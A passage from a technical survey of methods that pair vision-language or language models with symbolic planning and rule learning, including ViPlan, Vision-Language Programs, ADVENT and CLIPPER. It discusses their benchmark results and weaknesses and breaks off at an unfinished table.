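These results seem to conflict with pix2pred's, where planning with predicates did at least as well as ViLa. The main difference is probably that ViPlan fixes its vocabulary in advance, including predicates that pix2pred's search might well have dropped.

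Results also depend on how the two approaches are compared. Merler and colleagues point to DKPROMPT, an earlier system whose evaluation showed a large advantage for the symbolic approach on five household tasks. In that evaluation, only the symbolic system could replan after a failed check, whereas ViPlan also lets the direct planner replan.

### Accuracy by predicate

The paper gives the share of correct answers for each Blocksworld predicate. These are the figures for the hard tasks, without step-by-step reasoning. `clear(x)` means nothing is on top of block x.

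| Model | `clear` | `on` | `inColumn` | Hard tasks solved by Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100% | 95% | 99% | 15 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 9 of 25 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 54% | 79% | 94% | 0 of 25 |
| AyaVision 32B | 59% | 55% | 79% | 0 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 54% | 82% | 98% | 0 of 25 |

For the weaker models, accuracy on `clear` is close to chance. ViPlan explains that the question "Is this block the topmost of its column?" concerns a whole column, whereas `on` concerns one pair of blocks. A program could compute `clear` from `on`, as VisualPredicator does with its derived predicates, but this wouldn't always help. With six blocks, computing `clear` for each block takes five correct `on` labels. InternVL3.5 labels `on` correctly 95% of the time, so if its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time, whereas it answers the direct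 question almost perfectly.

These percentages are also less impressive than they look, because most propositions in Blocksworld are false. Six blocks give 30 ordered pairs, and `on` can be true of at most five of them. A program that always answered "no" would therefore answer at least 83% of the `on` questions about a first picture correctly. AyaVision's 55% is far below this, which fits the paper's finding that the AyaVision models strongly tend to answer "yes".

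DeepSeek-VL2 tends to answer "no". This lowers its accuracy only a little on `on` and `inColumn`, but on the simple tasks it gets only 23% of the `clear` questions right, presumably because three blocks in four columns mostly have nothing on top of them. Overall accuracy doesn't show these biases, so a test of a detector should report accuracy separately for true and false propositions.

Overall accuracy in Blocksworld also includes `leftOf` and `rightOf`, which describe how the columns are arranged. The strongest models label these perfectly, but the move action neither requires nor changes them. In a task with five blocks and five columns, they make up 40 of the 90 propositions, so nearly half the questions about the first picture can't affect the plan.

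In the household domain, `nextto`, `open` and `reachable` stay below 90% even for the best models, while `holding` and `inside` do better. Some of these mistakes are probably disagreements about meaning. The simulator has an exact test for whether the robot can reach a window, but the model is asked only whether the window is within reach, and a person looking at the same picture might also hesitate. Better vision wouldn't settle how near two objects must be to count as next to each other, but a more exact question might.

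### How small errors add up

A planner needs the whole state to be right, or at least the part its plan depends on, so high accuracy on individual predicates may not be enough. If a state has 20 predicates and a VLM labels each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers. On the same assumption, the chance of getting all of them right is:

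| Accuracy per answer | All 20 right | All 120 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 67% | 9% |
| 99% | 82% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

On ViPlan's simple Blocksworld tasks, Qwen3-VL 32B answered 98% of the questions correctly and solved 72% of the tasks. On the hard tasks, it answered 96% of the questions correctly but solved none of the tasks.

The formula is only a rough guide, though, and it is too pessimistic for the best models. InternVL3.5 38B answered 98% correctly on the hard tasks. A first picture with six blocks and four columns has 84 propositions, so the formula gives the model an 18% chance of labelling that picture perfectly, yet the model solved 60% of the tasks. Some wrong labels don't affect the plan, and the checks before and after each action catch others. Mistakes also tend to cluster in difficult pictures, so more of the other pictures are labelled perfectly.

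Mistakes can also persist. In one Blocksworld episode, the VLM wrongly judged that an orange block was not the topmost in its column, so the planner ruled out a move that the task required and found no plan. In a household episode, the VLM classified an open window as closed, and the robot tried to open it. Merler and colleagues set the models to answer as predictably as possible, so repeating a question about an unchanged picture will usually produce the same mistake. Adding the earlier answers to the prompt, with a note that one of them was probably wrong, made no significant difference.

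Part of the problem is that a yes-no answer doesn't show how certain the VLM is. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses ViPlan's Ground method as a baseline and replaces the yes or no with a probability, taken from the VLM's scores for its possible answers. The system updates each proposition's probability as it receives new images, and plans with the states that are likely enough. Liang and colleagues had suggested something similar for the jug that is probably full. Using probabilities should help with the orange block, since one doubtful "no" would no longer rule out the move for good. It helps less if the VLM is confidently wrong.

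It is also unclear whether newer models will solve the problem by themselves. Merler and colleagues found little difference between GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. With Ground, each solved 4 of the 75 household tasks. This compares only two models, and they report no scores for models released in 2026, which may well label better.

### Planning from a blank picture

To test whether success at a task shows that a system understood the picture, Merler and colleagues reran InternVL3.5 38B with a blank image in place of every picture and left all the text unchanged.

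| Tasks solved out of 75 | Real pictures | Blank pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, Ground | 62 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, Plan | 12 | 3 |
| Household, Ground | 3 | 0 |
| Household, Plan | 18 | 18 |

In the household domain, direct planning did as well without images as with them. The text contains the goal, the rules for each action, the results of earlier attempts and descriptions of objects out of view, which is apparently enough to solve some tasks by sensible guessing. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a later system tested on ViPlan, also describes this domain as providing initial and goal states in words rather than images. A high score in this domain is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what is in the room from images.

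Although the totals were equal, with blank pictures the model solved more of the simple household tasks (16 instead of 11) and fewer of the hard ones (0 instead of 5). The pictures may have distracted it on short tasks and helped it on long ones, but with 25 tasks per level and a single run, some of this could be chance.

Ground's collapse in Blocksworld is reassuring because it means the plans depended on labels that came from the pictures. The household result adds little, since Ground had solved only three tasks there. The same test would be easy to run on the hallway robot. If its detector still reports shoes by the door when the photograph is blank, the label comes from the wording of the question or from what hallways usually contain.

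Passing the test wouldn't prove that the detector relies on the shoes, because a detector that responds to the doormat also fails on a blank picture. Telling the two apart would require removing the shoes from the picture and leaving the doormat in place.

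## Learning a visual rule from a few labelled images: Vision-Language Programs

ViPlan uses a hand-written vocabulary and hand-written operators, and relies on a VLM only for labelling. In a Bongard problem, the solver starts with neither a vocabulary nor a rule. Mikhail Bongard devised these puzzles as a challenge for artificial intelligence. Each one consists of a few images that fit a hidden rule and a few that don't, and the solver has to state the rule, such as "the image contains triangles".

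Programs made little headway on Bongard problems for decades. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a program by Harry Foundalis reliably solved about 10 of Bongard's 100 problems. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) describes a search for the most probable rule, but only among sentences in a language that people had designed. VLMs did better, but the best model in *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), OpenAI's o1, solved only 43 of the 100 on average, and GPT-4o solved 25. Both models are long out of date, but *RuleForge*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, still lists abstract rule induction as a weakness of such models, citing earlier analyses.

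*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces Vision-Language Programs (VLP), a method in which a VLM proposes the vocabulary and labels the images, and a search program finds the rule.

### From a dozen photographs to a program

In their main example, the positive photographs all show a birthday cake with candles. When the researchers asked a VLM for the rule directly, it answered that the positive images contain "a candle or candles", which is also true of one negative image. VLP returned this program, here slightly simplified:

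```
exists_object(get_objects(image), birthday cake)
AND exists_object(get_objects(image), candles)
```

It gets there in three stages:

1. The VLM looks at all the example images and lists objects, properties and actions that seem important, such as `candles`, `colorful` and `blow`. The prompt sets the number of each. For photographs of people handling things, it is 10 objects, 5 properties and 10 actions.
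2. The VLM then looks at each image separately and turns it into a list, using only the words from stage 1. `get_objects` might produce `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`, and `get_actions` produces a similar list of actions.
3. A search program builds candidate rules and compares their answers with the labels of the example images. The lists from stage 2 already exist by then, so the search never has to query the VLM.

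On a new image, the VLM writes the lists and the program does the rest.

The rules are programs built from a typed grammar, in which each piece has a type and fits only where the grammar allows that type. `exists_object` takes a list and an object and returns true or false, and `AND` takes two true-or-false values and returns another, so the grammar can't produce a program that applies `AND` to a cake and the number 3. The grammar also has functions for properties and actions, and for some datasets it includes counting, comparison and exclusive or. `exists_object_with_property(list, cube, small)` requires a small cube, whereas separate tests for a cube and for something small would also accept a large cube beside a small ball.

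The search runs for at most ten seconds and returns the program that classifies the most example images correctly. If several programs are equally accurate, it returns the one with the highest prior weight.

### How the symbols get their weights

The prior depends mostly on the words in the program. (The paper calls them symbols.) For a symbol `e`, let `n_pos` and `n_neg` be the numbers of positive and negative images in which it occurs, and `N_pos` the total number of positive images. Its weight is

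`w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg)`

The first factor measures how many of the positive images contain the symbol. The second measures how many of the images containing the symbol are positive.

Suppose there are six positive and six negative images. If the VLM lists `candles` in all six positive images and one negative one, its weight is 6/6 × 6/7, or 0.86. If it lists `birthday cake` in all six positive images and three negative ones, the weight is 6/6 × 6/9, or 0.67. A symbol found in one positive and one negative image has a weight of 0.08, and one found in no positive image has a fixed weight of 0.01.

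`candles` alone classifies 11 of the 12 images correctly, and `birthday cake` alone classifies 9. `candles AND birthday cake` gets all 12 right, provided that the negative image with candles has no cake. But if that image shows a church, `candles AND NOT altar` also gets all 12 right. The prior of a program is the product of the weights of its parts, so the weight of 0.01 on `altar` gives the second program a lower prior than the first.

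This is sensible here, but it makes rules about something missing harder to find. If the rule were "there are no shoes in the hallway", `shoes` would occur only in negative images and get the lowest possible weight. The search could still find the rule, since accuracy counts first, but it explores symbols with higher weights earlier and has only ten seconds.

The weights matter little in practice. When Wüst and colleagues replaced them with equal weights, average scores changed by at most about one point, and one of the five models did slightly better.

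### Results on five datasets

The researchers compared VLP with direct prompting, in which the same VLM states a rule in words and then answers yes or no for each new image. They used five open VLMs and five datasets:

- Bongard-HOI has photographs of people interacting with objects, such as carrying a surfboard.
- Bongard-OpenWorld has photographs of freely chosen concepts, such as a lighthouse by the sea.
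- Bongard-RWR turns Bongard's abstract concepts into photographs, for example of round and non-round things.
- COCOLogic has photographs with logical rules, such as "a dog or a car but not both".
- CLEVR-Hans3 has computer-generated scenes with rules such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere".

The Bongard datasets have 6 positive and 6 negative examples per task, and the other two have 10 of each. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive images and the accuracy on negative images, so guessing gets 50%. Each cell lists the score for direct prompting first, then the score for VLP.

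| Model | Average | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 57.4 → 70.9 | 60.5 → 77.7 | 59.2 → 67.5 | 47.2 → 53.9 | 71.5 → 81.0 | 48.3 → 74.4 |
| InternVL3 14B | 61.5 → 68.3 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 62.5 → 64.7 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 78.4 → 76.7 | 48.3 → 73.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 → 65.5 | 59.8 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 46.4 → 52.5 | 77.9 → 70.1 | 50.0 → 76.1 |
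| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60.1 → 69.5 | 65.2 → 68.8 | 66.2 → 62.9 | 49.7 → 49.2 | 73.2 → 80.5 | 46.1 → 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 63.4 → 68.9 | 69.0 → 74.5 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 55.8 → 58.3 | 73.9 → 79.1 | 50.0 → 66.1 |

The average gain is between 5.5 and 13.5 points, and VLP loses in 5 of the 25 comparisons. The largest loss is 7.8 points, for Kimi-VL on COCOLogic.

Much of the gain comes from CLEVR-Hans3, where direct prompting does no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 10 points for the smallest InternVL3, but only 2 to 3 points for the other four models. CLEVR-Hans3 has just three tasks with 20 test images each, and one learned rule classifies all 20, so a single lucky or unlucky rule can change the score a lot. This may be why a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has the best result there.

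The method helps most consistently on Bongard-HOI, a set of 166 tasks on which all five models improved. Nothing works well on Bongard-RWR, where photographs illustrate concepts such as roundness and the best score is 58.3%.

### Against reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, so they might find the rule without a search. Wüst and colleagues compared three of them with VLP on the two datasets with the most complex logic. In the table, "Thinking" means direct prompting of a reasoning model, and "VLP" means VLP with a version of the model that doesn't reason, except in the last row, where GPT-5 reasons a little inside VLP. The token counts (a token is a short piece of text) indicate how much computation each method used.

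| Model and method | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, thinking | 52.2 | 106,446 | 30.0 | 46,941 |
| Kimi, VLP | 68.3 | 43,958 | 83.3 | 6,584 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 81.8 | 108,346 | 46.7 | 106,922 |
| Qwen3, VLP | 78.8 | 22,341 | 68.3 | 5,052 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 78.5 | 115,813 | 65.0 | 98,046 |
| GPT-5, VLP | 81.8 | 17,404 | 68.3 | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, some thinking and VLP | 84.3 | 183,387 | 70.0 | 84,642 |

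Plain VLP was more accurate than thinking in five of the six comparisons, and it always used far fewer tokens. With GPT-5, it used nearly seven times fewer on COCOLogic and about twelve times fewer on CLEVR-Hans3. The token counts are probably the stronger result, because each accuracy figure comes from one run. GPT-5's 3.3-point lead with VLP on CLEVR-Hans3 amounts to two of the 60 test images. Kimi's 30% is well below chance, which suggests that some of its runs ended without a usable answer.

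Combining reasoning with VLP gave the best GPT-5 scores, but on COCOLogic it used over ten times as many tokens as VLP without reasoning. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer model might well find these rules directly.

### The search does the work

Wüst and colleagues tested whether VLP helps only because it makes the VLM describe each image carefully before the search for a rule. They gave the VLM the lists from stage 2, without the images, and asked it to find the rule itself. This did no better than prompting it directly with the images. InternVL3 14B averaged 61.5 either way, and the other models did slightly worse with the lists, though Qwen3-VL had only one run and often got stuck in its reasoning without giving an answer. Combining the same lists with the search produced the gains in the table above, so those gains come from the search.

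This matches pix2pred, where the VLM proposed useful predicates but selected poorly among them. The search can test thousands of combinations against the labels, whereas a VLM writing a rule in words has to pick one without testing it.

The search also makes better use of additional examples. When Wüst and colleagues increased the number of example images from 20 to 100, VLP improved while direct prompting stagnated or got worse. For "carry surfboard", VLP with InternVL3 14B and 20 images found the rule `exists_action(holding)`, which fits nearly all the examples but would also accept a person holding an umbrella. With InternVL3 8B and 100 images, it found a rule that accepts walking with a surfboard or holding one. A reader can spot the flaw in the first rule more easily than a flaw in a VLM's vague sentence about people at the beach.

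### Repairing a rule by editing its vocabulary

Wüst and colleagues claim that a person can improve a VLP rule by changing the language it is written in. They tested this twice on CLEVR-Hans3.

The first repair was to InternVL3. Its programs seldom mentioned size, although the correct rules depend on it. The researchers read the symbolic lists and found that the VLM had proposed `small` and `large` in stage 1 but often left them out when it described an image. They suspect this is because size is relative. So they added functions to the grammar that ask the VLM directly whether the image contains, say, a cube that is small compared with the other objects. Accuracy rose from about 74% to 96%. (The paper attributes this result to the 14B model but describes the original problem in the 8B one.)

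Qwen3-VL had the opposite problem. Its programs used the colors red and gold, which were irrelevant to the real rule but happened to separate the examples. For the rule about the small metal cube and sphere, one shortcut was "either a red object or no gold metallic cylinder, but not both", which correctly classifies 19 of the 20 example images. When the researchers removed `red` and `gold` from the vocabulary and reran the search, accuracy improved by 13.3%, which is eight more of the 60 test images if the figure means percentage points.

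These repairs are quick and required no retraining. A network that goes straight from pixels to an answer can't be repaired this way, because it has no word to delete. The red-and-gold rule also looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, since few sensible rules have that form.

But the researchers knew the correct rules, including that size mattered and that red and gold didn't. They also measured the improvement on the same three tasks in which they had found the problems. A user trying to discover a rule doesn't know it in advance, and deleting a color that belongs to the rule would make the results worse. People usually know that the color of a guest's coat has nothing to do with a household's rule about taking off shoes. It may be much harder to say which properties of a medical image are irrelevant.

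The deletion guarantees that no program can use red, though the VLM's other labels may still carry information about color (a form of leakage). The size question improves the labels, but they are no easier to inspect because the VLM still decides what counts as small.

### When the lists are wrong

The size problem is an example of a general weakness. VLP treats any proposition the VLM leaves off its list as false of the image, and the VLM has to cover all the objects and their properties in one answer. Wüst and colleagues think separate questions would give better labels, but asking them would take many more prompts, the same trade-off as in pix2pred.

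The prompt for `get_objects` also causes omissions. In one of its worked examples, a table and a cup are visible and both are on the list of objects, but the correct answer is an empty list because neither has any of the listed properties. A VLM that follows this example will leave out a table that has none of those properties. (The cake example contradicts it, since the cake there has no property and still appears.) Deleting a property such as `red` could therefore make an object disappear if the lists are generated again, because red was the only listed property it had. Someone who reads `exists_object(table)` in the final rule would have no reason to suspect that it depends on the list of properties.

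The VLM sometimes produces a malformed list. On COCOLogic, this happened with 13% of Kimi-VL's lists, typically because the model repeated the same items and never closed the list. Its action lists for Bongard-RWR failed 27% of the time. The system repairs such lists automatically, but Wüst and colleagues note that the repaired lists are less informative and may contain things that aren't in the image. This is probably one reason Kimi-VL has the lowest average with VLP.

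The vocabulary may also lack a word that the rule needs, and the search can't compensate for that. Wüst and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the proposed symbols with the ones in the correct rules. Bongard-RWR, the dataset with the worst scores, also had the lowest share of matches. VLP also can't build most spatial relations from separate symbols, because it doesn't track individual objects. For example, `shoes_at_door` would have to be a single symbol in the vocabulary, because VLP can't combine shoes, a door and nearness.

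### Faithful to the wrong examples

According to Wüst and colleagues, the losses on Bongard-OpenWorld come instead from mistakes in the dataset's labels, which state whether an image follows the rule. For "wooden floor living room", the positive examples include a dining area and a staircase. For "tomato dishes", one negative example is clearly a tomato dish. In a task about gift boxes with pink ribbons, both test images have white ribbons, so the one labelled positive doesn't follow the rule.

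A VLM answering directly tends to produce a loose rule that tolerates such mistakes. VLP looks for the program that fits the examples best, so it picks one that fits the staircase as well, and that program then fails on new images. VLP always ranks accuracy above the prior, so a complicated program that gets 12 images right beats a simple one that gets 11. The rule learners that accept a few misclassified examples were designed for this situation.

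This explanation is plausible, but it isn't clear how much of the loss it accounts for. The supplement documents four faulty tasks out of the 200 and describes the problem as systematic. A comparison on cleaned-up tasks would show how much of the loss comes from such faults.

### Symbols that no image shows

VLP gets its vocabulary from the example images. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gave a language model only the name of a class and asked what one would expect to see. This can produce hallucinated symbols, which sound relevant but never appear in the images. For example, Symbol-LLM suggested "presence of allergic response" for basophils, a type of white blood cell, and "high demand for housing" for satellite images of dense housing.

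In *Concept-RuleNet*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by starting from the images. A VLM lists what it sees in training images of each class, and a language model uses these lists to propose symbols and combine up to three of them into a rule. The language model then rates how likely the class is given the rule, and the system keeps rules that score above 0.7. For a new image, a VLM estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule's score for that image is the lowest of its symbols' probabilities, and a class's score is the highest of its rules' scores.

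Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer hallucinated symbols and an average gain of about 5 points in accuracy over Symbol-LLM. The 50% figure appears only in their abstract. The closest evidence in the body of the paper is a comparison in which a VLM estimates how likely each symbol is to be present in the images, and Concept-RuleNet's symbols score higher. But a VLM is the same kind of model that might have hallucinated the symbols, and no people checked them in this comparison.

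Some of the published examples also look doubtful. For lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, the VLM's list of visual concepts refers to the dermis, a layer of the skin, although the pictures show individual blood cells. One of the resulting rules contains the symbol "lymphocyte characteristics are observed". This symbol isn't hallucinated, but it explains nothing, because the VLM has to recognize a lymphocyte to decide whether it is true.

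VLP is partly protected against both problems because it tests symbols against labelled examples. A symbol that the VLM finds in none of the images can't help separate them. But a symbol like the one about lymphocyte characteristics would pass this test if the VLM labelled it correctly, and would probably give the most accurate program.

The rules in Concept-RuleNet also decide only part of the answer. The system averages their scores with the prediction of an ordinary VLM, giving the rules 50% to 70% of the weight. On one set of satellite images, raising their weight from 70% to 90% lowered accuracy from 57% to 48%. On blood cells, the full system was right only 18% of the time, compared with about 12% for the same VLM alone. Someone who reads the rule behind a prediction therefore sees only part of the reason for it.

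### Letting the VLM write the rule

*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, September 2026) reverses this division of work, with people supplying the vocabulary and the VLM writing the rule. The task is to judge whether a 4×4 Sudoku is valid when its cells contain pictures, such as handwritten digits or items of clothing. The vocabulary has five predicates, which state whether two cells are in the same row, column, block or location, or have the same value.

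The VLM receives three labelled boards and proposes a rule in first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"). A program turns the rule into a function that gives each board a degree of truth between 0 and 1. It also trains a small neural network that compares the pictures, so that valid boards score high and corrupted ones low. The VLM then receives its earlier rules with their scores and proposes another, up to 20 times.

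It found the right rule for three of the four kinds of pictures, after 19 attempts with digits, 13 with letters and 9 with Japanese characters. In slightly shortened form, the rule for digits is

`for all x, y: NOT same_location(x, y) AND (same_row(x, y) OR same_column(x, y) OR same_block(x, y)) implies NOT same_value(x, y)`

With clothing, it had found only part of the rule after 20 attempts.

Unlike the sentences VLMs produce for Bongard problems, this rule is exact, and the repeated checking seems to help. But the test is easier than it looks, because the predicates for rows, columns and blocks nearly describe Sudoku, which the VLM certainly knows from its training. The loop also stops when a rule scores at least 0.95 on the test set, so the test data help to choose the rule, and the reported score for letters is only 0.90. Before the VLM began, Afshari and colleagues had used the correct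 rule to choose the neural network's settings. They then tried the digit rule on ten other sets of boards, where it matched or beat earlier systems for all four kinds of pictures, including clothing. This shows that the network works well with the right rule, which a person could easily have written by hand.

Afshari and colleagues leave automatic discovery of the vocabulary, which VLP assigns to the VLM, to future work. Their system also has a labelling problem. The labels for row, column, block and location are exact because they follow from a cell's position, but `same_value` comes from the neural network, which learned it by making the rule true for valid boards. It measures how similar two pictures are to the network, without having to identify the digits. A high score on whole boards therefore doesn't show that `same_value` is correct for any particular pair of cells.

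## Predicates defined in logic or code: ADVENT and CLIPPER

Some systems use only predicates that a computer can evaluate without a neural network, like `same_row` in the Sudoku experiment. A language model proposes these predicates and must define each one in logic or ordinary code. This only works if a program can read the data, so these systems learn from tables, texts and lists of facts rather than photographs.

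### Inductive logic programming

An inductive logic programming (ILP) learner starts with background knowledge (facts about the domain) and positive and negative examples of a concept. It searches for clauses that, combined with the background knowledge, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give a simple example. The background knowledge records who is whose mother or father, and the learner has to work out what a grandparent is. It can find these three clauses:

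```
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The rules use Prolog notation, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and two clauses with the same left-hand side are alternatives. So X is a grandparent of Z if `inv(X,Y)` and `inv(Y,Z)` both hold for some Y.

The learner invented the predicate `inv` because it shortens the definition, which would otherwise need four clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. ILP researchers call this predicate invention, and it matters most when the given vocabulary can't express the rule at all.

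Predicate invention is hard because there are so many possible new predicates and most are useless. According to Yu and colleagues, established systems therefore need a person to narrow the search. Metagol requires templates for the clauses, and Popper requires a list of the kinds of predicates it may define. The invented predicates also get uninformative names such as `inv_1`.

### How ADVENT invents a predicate

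ADVENT, the system by Yu and colleagues, has a language model do the inventing. For each new concept, it works as follows:

1. A quick rule search on a tenth of the examples tests the existing vocabulary. If every clause it finds covers only the one example it started from, the vocabulary is probably too poor, and ADVENT turns to the language model. Otherwise it skips to step 5.
2. The model receives the existing predicates, five positive and two negative examples, and every predicate it invented for earlier concepts, with names and definitions. It writes one or more new predicates as Prolog clauses.
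3. Prolog loads the clauses and returns any error message to the model. It then runs each new predicate on a sample of examples, and the model sees the results for positive and negative examples side by side. The model can revise its proposal, with at most three rounds in total.
4. The quick search from step 1 runs again with the larger vocabulary. If it still finds nothing, the attempt counts as a failure.
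5. Aleph, an older ILP program that can't invent predicates well by itself, searches for the final rule.

Useful predicates and finished rules go into a pool for later concepts.

Yu and colleagues tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush. To keep the model from reciting the rules of poker, they disguised the data as a well-known puzzle about trains. Each hand became a train, each card a car, each suit a shape and each rank a load number. When they asked the model what the data described, it named the train puzzle. With neutral labels such as X1 and X2, it recognized poker immediately, so the disguise apparently has to give the data a convincing alternative meaning.

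For one pair, the model's first idea in one run was a shared suit. Prolog's results showed that this was also true of negative examples. The model then wrote a predicate that listed the suits and ranks in each hand, which made the repeated ranks in the positive examples easy to see. Translated back into poker terms, a predicate that ADVENT learned for this concept is:

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2),
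                            C1 \= C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
```

A hand has a duplicate rank if it contains two different cards (`\=` means "is not") with the same rank. This definition doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

For a straight (five cards in sequence), the model defined `has_consecutive_ranks`, which requires the highest rank to be the lowest plus 4 and reuses `has_duplicate_rank` to exclude repeated ranks. This misses the straight from ten to ace because an ace has rank 1 in the data. Aleph found a second clause that covers this case.

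### Results against learners without the model

The figures below are averages over seven language models, with five runs for each of the nine concepts. A run counted as a success only if it produced the correct rule.

| Method | Concepts learned |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in no fixed order | 0% |
| Model invents predicates once, without a check | 58% |
| Model criticizes its own proposals | 73% |
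| Prolog checks the proposals (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool of earlier predicates | 67% |

Aleph's zero partly reflects its background knowledge, which gave it no way to require that two cards be different. Aleph therefore couldn't define a pair, though a person could have added that condition in one line. When each card had a numbered slot, Aleph alone learned six of the nine concepts, but it needed ten clauses to define one pair, one for each combination of two slots. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare ADVENT with Popper or other learners that invent predicates without a language model.

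The evidence that checking helps is more convincing. Checking helped most where the first proposals were poor, raising the success rate from 31% to 93% with the model MiMo-V2-Omni and from 51% to 87% with DeepSeek-R1. Self-criticism was less reliable and lowered the rate for QwQ-32B from 62% to 49%.

The pool mattered most for concepts that combine earlier ones. With it, success rose from 63% to 94% on straight flushes and from 34% to 63% on royal flushes. Success on flushes fell from 100% to 91%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to distracting predicates in the pool. But this drop may be due to chance, since each figure covers only 35 runs. Success on the hand "one pair" also differed by six points with and without the pool, even though that concept comes first, when the pool should still be empty.

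All nine concepts come from one card game, and the facts about suits and ranks are perfect, so these results don't show how well the method would work on messier data.

### What a name promises

The name `has_duplicate_rank` describes its clause exactly, but the finished rule, `one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand)`, is too broad. It is also true of two pairs, three of a kind, a full house and four of a kind. The error doesn't show up in the training data because the negative examples for each concept were lower-ranked hands, and no hand that ranks below one pair has a repeated rank.

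Someone who relies on the names might later define a full house as `three_of_a_kind(Hand), one_pair(Hand)`. The learned definition of `one_pair` would make this rule true of every three of a kind.

A predicate's name is therefore a guess about its extension, and the guess can be wrong even when the definition works. To test how well language models make such guesses, Gentili and colleagues took small sets of hand-written rules about families, arithmetic and co-authors, replaced predicate names with placeholders such as `h0`, and asked seven models, all now old, to supply names. Each model answered three times and then chose among its answers. By the paper's count, GPT-4o and o3-mini each restored 25 of 26 names, Gemini 1.5 Flash restored 21, and FalconMamba, the weakest, restored only one.

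The rules were also easy, since programs about grandparents and even numbers are common in textbooks. The method did much worse on 24 predicates from a chemistry dataset. The paper calls it unsuccessful there and notes that only an expert could judge many of the suggestions.

Four of the models then scored the suggested names, and 14 people scored most of them too. The two groups mostly agreed, but the disagreements are informative:

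- One rule computes a least common multiple by multiplying two numbers and dividing the result by another number. For the multiplication, the model judges preferred `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` to `multiply`. This name describes what the predicate is for in that one rule, and a reader who met it elsewhere would have no idea that it multiplies.
- For a predicate that means "is a divisor of", the model judges gave `divides` and `divisibleBy` the same score, although 3 divides 6 and 6 is divisible by 3. They scored `isDivisor`, the correct name, lower than both. The people ranked it highest.
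- People make such mistakes too. Eight of the 14 gave full or half marks to `ancestor` as a name for the parent relation.

The most useful example is a rule that Popper learned from a map. Its invented predicate has two clauses:

```
inv1(V0,V1) :- road(V0,V1).
inv1(V0,V1) :- one_way(V0,V1).
```

Two of the models suggested `is_connected`, which the paper counts as correct, and the model judges gave it the same average score as `directly_connected`. But the name could mislead a reader about direction. If the only road between the market and the station is a one-way street from the market to the station, `inv1(market, station)` is true and `inv1(station, market)` is false. Few people would say that the market is connected to the station but the station isn't connected to the market, so a reader who relied on the name could wrongly conclude that the street can be driven both ways. Many people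 would also call two places connected if the route goes through a third, which `inv1` excludes.

Because the definition is only two short clauses, a reader can see the problem and choose a better name, such as `one_step_to`. The predicates that a VLM labels in pix2pred have no clause to compare with the name.

### CLIPPER: rules as Python functions

ADVENT leaves the final rule to Aleph. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a model write the rules themselves. They took SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, and replaced its search for the next rule with a request to a coding model. They call the result CLIPPER. It learns to sort examples into a positive and a negative class:

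1. Every training example starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. CLIPPER draws up to 100 examples, favoring those with high weights, and shows them to the model with their labels. The model writes a Python function `covers(x)` that returns true for a cluster of mostly positive examples.
3. CLIPPER runs the function on the whole training set. Let `p` be the total weight of the positive examples it covers and `q` the total weight of the negative ones.
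4. The rule gets the weight `α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))`, where `ε` is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CLIPPER keeps the rule if `√p − √q` is large enough, and otherwise adjusts a default score.
5. The weight of each covered positive example is multiplied by `e^(−α)` and that of each covered negative one by `e^α`. After rescaling, the next round begins.

Suppose a rule covers positive examples with a total weight of 0.30 and negative ones with a total weight of 0.05. Then `α` is about 0.9. The weight of the covered positives falls to 0.12 and that of the covered negatives rises to 0.12, so the same rule would be useless in the next round and the model has to find a different one.

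CLIPPER classifies a new case by adding the default score to the weights of the rules that cover it. If the total is positive, it predicts the positive class. It uses no language model at this stage.

### CLIPPER's errors on tables and text

Kumar and colleagues used eight tabular datasets from earlier research on interpretable models. The tasks include predicting income, strokes, repeat offending, loan repayment and whether water is safe to drink. They also used five text datasets, two for detecting spam and three for judging whether a review is positive. The coding model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each learner got wrong, averaged over ten runs. The average for tabular datasets leaves out one that was too small.

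| Task | Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
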